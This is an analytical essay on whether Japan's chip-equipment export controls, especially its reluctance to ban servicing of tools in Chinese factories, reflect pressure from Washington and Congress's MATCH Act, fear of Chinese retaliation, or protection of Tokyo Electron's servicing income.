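Tokyo Electron and ASML keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate advanced chipmaking machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's spring 2026 newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Each wafer passes through many kinds of machine, so a shortage of one kind holds up the others. If half the etching machines stop in a factory running at full capacity, its output can fall by about half even though every lithography machine still works.

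Estimates differ on how a servicing ban would affect China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a ban, thinks it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year, but it doubts this. Most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. If Tokyo Electron left, chip factories could hire the same engineers.

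Parts would be harder to replace. For example, the laser that supplies the light in a lithography machine wears out, and it usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply the lasers instead. There is also a large trade in unauthorised parts, some copied from leaked designs.

A servicing ban would probably hurt China less if it covered Tokyo Electron's machines than if it covered ASML's. *Lithography War*, a commentary by the pseudonymous writer @lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that 350 advanced lithography machines in China depend on ASML for parts and service. In ChinaTalk's view, China has no good substitute for these. Chinese etching and deposition machines, by contrast, are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though China would struggle to build enough of them quickly.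 Tokyo Electron could therefore permanently lose customers to Chinese rivals without much effect on Chinese chipmaking. This gives Japan a better argument against a servicing ban than the Netherlands has, but the argument also protects Tokyo Electron's income.

The income at stake is hard to estimate. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income, which looks too high for Tokyo Electron. A quarter of its sales in the year to March 2026 would be about 611 billion yen, nearly three-quarters of its China sales. The 25% figure more likely covers servicing in all countries. If servicing made up a quarter of the company's China sales, it would be worth about 210 billion yen a year. Servicing income is also steadier than machine sales because factories need maintenance even in years when they buy no new machines.

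### Threats from both sides

Washington's main threat was to apply the foreign direct product rule to Japanese machines. Tokyo Electron would then have needed American permission for exports to China that METI had already approved. Leonard and colleagues reported that even the smallest amount of American technology could bring a machine under the rule, and that allies considered the rule draconian. A senior Biden administration official, speaking anonymously, said Washington preferred a diplomatic solution but would not exclude using the rule.

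Japanese companies had good reason to fear the US foreign direct product rule. A study by Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, cited by Domino Theory, found that American restrictions applied through the rule affected Japan's exports, while Japan's own export restrictions generally did not.

American equipment makers wanted Washington to use this leverage. According to Leonard and colleagues, they had suggested that it warn allies that their companies could face extra licensing requirements if they kept servicing Chinese customers that American firms could not. Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August 2024. They said unilateral controls were harming American companies and urged the administration to use "all forms of leverage available" to win allies' cooperation. They said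 they would support tariffs on allied machines that competed directly with American ones, if necessary.

Senior Chinese officials had also repeatedly threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale or servicing of chipmaking equipment, according to people familiar with the matter. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared China would cut off minerals that carmakers need. One of the sources said Toyota was deeply involved in Japan's chip policy, partly because it had invested in TSMC's new site in Kumamoto.

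The public statements were much more cautious. Toyota said only that it was constantly considering how best to procure what it needed. METI had no immediate comment, and Tokyo Electron declined to comment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it opposed efforts to draw other countries into a technology blockade but didn't threaten Japan with any specific measure.

The reported fear about minerals was plausible. In 2010 China suspended exports of rare earths to Japan after a clash in the East China Sea, although analysts disagree about how deliberate this was. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. American officials were reportedly working with Japan to secure mineral supplies, so they seem to have considered the fear a real obstacle to a deal.

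On 15 October, the top Republican and the top Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee increased the pressure in a letter to Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada (The Japan Times, 2024). They warned that if Japan did not tighten its controls, Washington could impose its own on Japanese companies or deny American chip subsidies to toolmakers that sold to China. They also rejected the argument that export restrictions had materially harmed companies like Tokyo Electron.

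Domino Theory read the letter as a request to restrict machines for mature chips in the 50 to 180 nanometre range. That went beyond the American export controls, which explicitly targeted advanced chips. The letter is firmer evidence than the anonymous reports, but it shows the position of two influential lawmakers, who wanted more than the administration was asking for.

### The December 2024 exemption and what followed

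Washington did not carry out the threat against Japan. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan. CISTEC had asked for such an exemption in January 2023, but Washington's need for Japan's cooperation as a supplier is at least as good an explanation.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the exemption was simply a reward for METI's next list. Leonard and colleagues reported in early September that the planned American measures already exempted allies, and METI didn't publish its draft until January 2025. Several of METI's proposals matched items in the December rules. The two governments may have understood that Japan would match the American list and avoid the American rule, but the order of events can't prove it.

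The exemption left the servicing gap open. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the policy consultancy Capstone, concludes that the Biden administration applied significant diplomatic pressure but did not achieve full alignment. More than a year after the exemption, ChinaTalk said that Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips.

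The Dutch case is less clear than ChinaTalk suggests, because Domino Theory reported in 2024 that Washington had persuaded the Netherlands to regulate servicing. Both accounts could be right if the Dutch government required licences for some servicing and then granted them.

METI moved much closer to the American position on new equipment. WorldECR's *China warns it will counter Japanese export controls* (2025) also lists photoresists among the items Japan added in 2025.

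| What the administration or Congress wanted | What Japan had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No servicing of restricted machines in advanced Chinese factories | No general ban |
| Limits on spare parts | Licences for parts made specially for listed machines, with no public record of how many METI approves |
| Controls on more types of equipment | Ten new entries from May 2025 |
| Controls on photoresists | Some coverage from May 2025 |
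| Controls on machines for mature chips | No general control |
| Restrictions aimed at particular Chinese chipmakers | None in the equipment list |

METI came closest to restricting servicing with its 2025 entry on upgrades to immersion lithography machines, but companies can still maintain the machines as built. Its 2024 control on transistor recipes also excluded technology for maintaining tools. Both measures restricted what would make a factory more capable, but not ordinary maintenance.

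This distinction is reasonable if the aim is to stop China from advancing further, but it doesn't satisfy American officials who want to shut down existing advanced production. It also suits Tokyo Electron, which would lose some upgrade sales but keep its regular maintenance work. METI's restraint in controlling maintenance is consistent with influence from the company, but CISTEC's published requests were about spare parts and signed contracts, and CISTEC didn't use them to ask METI to leave repair work uncontrolled.

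### The MATCH Act

After 2024, most of the American pressure came from Congress. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration had not substantively updated the chip and equipment controls since December 2024 and had considered relaxing some of them. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act.

The sponsors' press release, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), describes a bill that would ban selling or servicing the most essential chipmaking tools anywhere in China and other countries of concern. The bill would also cut off exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by the Chinese chipmakers CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. It would exempt factories under American or allied control from the countrywide ban. CISTEC had sought similar treatment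 from METI in 2023 for Japanese and allied plants in China.

The bill would give American agencies 60 days after enactment to identify the equipment and factories it covers, Tom's Hardware reported. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies, mainly Japan and the Netherlands. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), includes a section on the "exhaustion of diplomatic recourse" and requires the agencies to list the supplier countries that have not adopted the controls. If talks failed, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule. Companies that broke the rule could be fined, lose access to American technology or have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk.

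The bill would replace the occasional threat Japan faced with a legal deadline. The Biden administration could decide for itself whether to exempt an ally, but under the bill, an administration that wanted more time would need a national security waiver.

TIMEWELL (2026), a company blog, reports that a House committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, extending the time for negotiations from 150 to 240 days but shortening the waiver. The substitute text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also gives the agencies 90 days to identify equipment and factories. Press accounts in November still gave the allied deadline as 150 days, possibly because they described the Senate's version.

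Lawmakers also dropped the bill's countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which etch wafers at very low temperatures and which Tokyo Electron and its American rival Lam Research both make. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*, which cites Reuters, says the change followed pushback from industry. It calls the change somewhat cosmetic, since existing controls already kept these machines from Chinese chipmakers. This is still one of the clearer cases of companies changing a proposed control, but it happened in Washington, and Lam had as much reason to ask for the change as Tokyo Electron did.

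According to @lithos_graphein, the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would also ban sales of all immersion machines to China. This would undo what Nikon gained from the 2024 overlay limit, which took less precise immersion machines off METI's list. That limit had brought Japan's controls into line with the existing American threshold.

Japanese companies could also get into trouble with China if they obeyed American rules. On 7 April 2026, five days after the sponsors announced the bill, China issued regulations against what it considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, says the regulations allow China to take countermeasures. Japanese associations had warned METI in 2020 that American and Chinese rules could conflict. A Japanese company that stopped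 servicing because of a Japanese rule might be less exposed to countermeasures than one that stopped because of an American rule, since the Japanese government would be regulating its own exporters. That gives Japan a reason to adopt some limits of its own if it thinks the bill will pass.

The Dutch government has publicly opposed the bill. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the United States should not determine export policy for Dutch companies. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The coverage focuses on ASML, so it reveals little about what METI, SEAJ or Tokyo Electron have told Washington. SEAJ did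 ask Washington in 2020 to exempt allies from its controls on foundational technologies.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. A House amendment had included its provisions in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and by November the Senate had added them to its version of the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad and said Congress might have to postpone it until the following year if it could not amend the text in time. He still expected enough political support to continue restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

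### Lobbying in Washington

Tokyo Electron has its own lobbyists in the United States. Tokyo Electron U.S. Holdings' *Lobbying Registration* (2023) took effect on 28 August 2023, about five weeks after METI's equipment list came into force. ProPublica's *Lobbying by TOKYO ELECTRON U.S. HOLDINGS, INC* lists the bills the company named in its filings up to early 2024. They all concerned taxes or the building of chip plants, so export controls were not the obvious reason for registering.

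By 2025 Tokyo Electron was lobbying the US government on export controls. In the first quarter of that year, its American arm, Tokyo Electron U.S. Holdings, paid an outside firm, Girard Government Relations, $30,000 for work that also covered chip subsidies and tax credits. The firm's filing (Girard Government Relations, 2025) lists export controls as a subject it raised with both houses of Congress, the National Security Council and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Tokyo Electron U.S. Holdings' *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 20 July 2026, shows that the company's own lobbyists also discussed export controls with Congress, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department.

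Tokyo Electron's American competitors lobby on a large scale. Applied Materials (2026) reports spending $2.41 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $3.34 million in 2025. At the rate Tokyo Electron paid Girard, a full year would cost $120,000, less than 4% of Applied Materials' 2025 total. The real gap is probably smaller, because the $120,000 excludes what Tokyo Electron spent on its own staff. Applied Materials' total also covers lobbying on other subjects, such as tax and research.

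American lobbying rules require companies to disclose which subjects they lobbied on and whom they contacted, but not what they asked for. Tokyo Electron may have opposed a servicing ban, sought to keep Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rule, or only asked officials what they were planning. Its lobbying in Washington could also have affected Japanese controls, because METI has taken several thresholds from American lists. If a company persuaded the Commerce Department to choose a different threshold, METI might later adopt the same one.

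### Was Japan protecting its equipment makers?

American critics think Japanese companies profited while American ones made the sacrifices. The MATCH Act's sponsors complain of "backfilling", in which allied companies supply tools that American firms are not allowed to sell. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, accuses foreign suppliers of free riding and delaying alignment with US controls.

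The congressional investigation of October 2025 gave this complaint some support. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) named Tokyo Electron and ASML alongside the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. According to Yahoo Finance's *China's chipmakers bought $38 billion in U.S. and allied tools*, the committee found that inconsistent rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. In July 2026, TrendForce similarly noted that the three countries' equipment lists, definitions of end users and maintenance restrictions still differed, and that American suppliers generally faced the tightest limits.

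However, the American companies also sold a lot to China. Domino Theory reports that China accounted for 43% of Applied Materials' sales and 42% of Lam Research's in the first quarter of 2024. Tokyo Electron's share for the year to March 2024 was 44%. The Chinese boom lifted all three companies, so looser Japanese rules can't explain most of it. The complaint is stronger for advanced factories, where American companies had to withdraw their engineers and Japanese companies did not.

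The House Select Committee on the CCP treated the problem as partly domestic. Its *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) shows that it had also questioned American toolmakers about their Chinese business.

Some evidence suggests that Japan took its equipment makers' interests into account. Leonard and colleagues wrote that Tokyo Electron's concerns, along with Toyota's, were a major consideration for Japanese officials. Their report relies on anonymous sources and does not describe a specific request, but it concerns the company, subject and period at issue. METI is unlikely to have ignored the main Japanese company that a servicing ban would hurt.

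Japan also had a legal reason to resist, because METI's list controls items and does not single out countries or customers. A ban on servicing at advanced Chinese factories would require METI to judge customers and what they make. But METI could have restricted a good deal of servicing without naming China in a new rule, by using its catch-all notices to exporters and its reviews of parts for listed machines.

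Fear of China is a better explanation, but it doesn't fit everything Japan did.

| Date | What China said or did | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Urged Japan to reconsider planned chip controls | The controls | Commerce ministry statement |
| September 2024 | Reportedly warned Japan of severe retaliation | Further limits on sales and servicing | Anonymous sources |
| April 2025 | Said it would take "necessary measures" | The new controls | Commerce ministry statement |
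| June 2026 | Put 40 Japanese organisations on export control and watch lists | National security | Official measure |
| September 2026 | Required deposits of up to 99.2% on a Japanese chipmaking chemical | Unfairly low prices | Official measure |

TechNode is the source for the 2024 statement, and WorldECR for the 2025 one. The reported warning of September 2024 covered both sales and servicing, yet METI later added ten types of equipment to its export controls. If fear of retaliation had decided Japan's policy, METI should have avoided restricting either one.

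Japan may have thought that China would tolerate a longer control list more easily than a servicing ban. Domino Theory argues that Japan preferred to tighten its controls quietly and in small steps, and notes that the additions of September 2024 attracted almost no press coverage. Adding an item to the list affects future orders, and many of the affected customers can look for another supplier. A servicing ban would threaten factories that are already running, so China would have more reason to respond at once. But a ban would also cost Tokyo Electron regular income, so a wish to protect its industry would explain Japan's choice just as well.

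China's 2026 measures against Japan are weak evidence that it was punishing Japan for its equipment controls. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) dates the worsening of relations to November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China required deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, but presented them as a provisional measure in a case about dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the June measures concerned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. These cases show that China was willing to restrict trade with Japan in a political dispute, which makes the fears of 2024 look reasonable.

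Toyota's warning complicates the argument that Japan resisted a servicing ban to protect its chip equipment industry. If the warning persuaded Japanese officials, then industry did influence the policy, but through a carmaker that wanted to keep its supply of minerals and had no servicing income to protect. Tokyo Electron would have benefited without having to ask.
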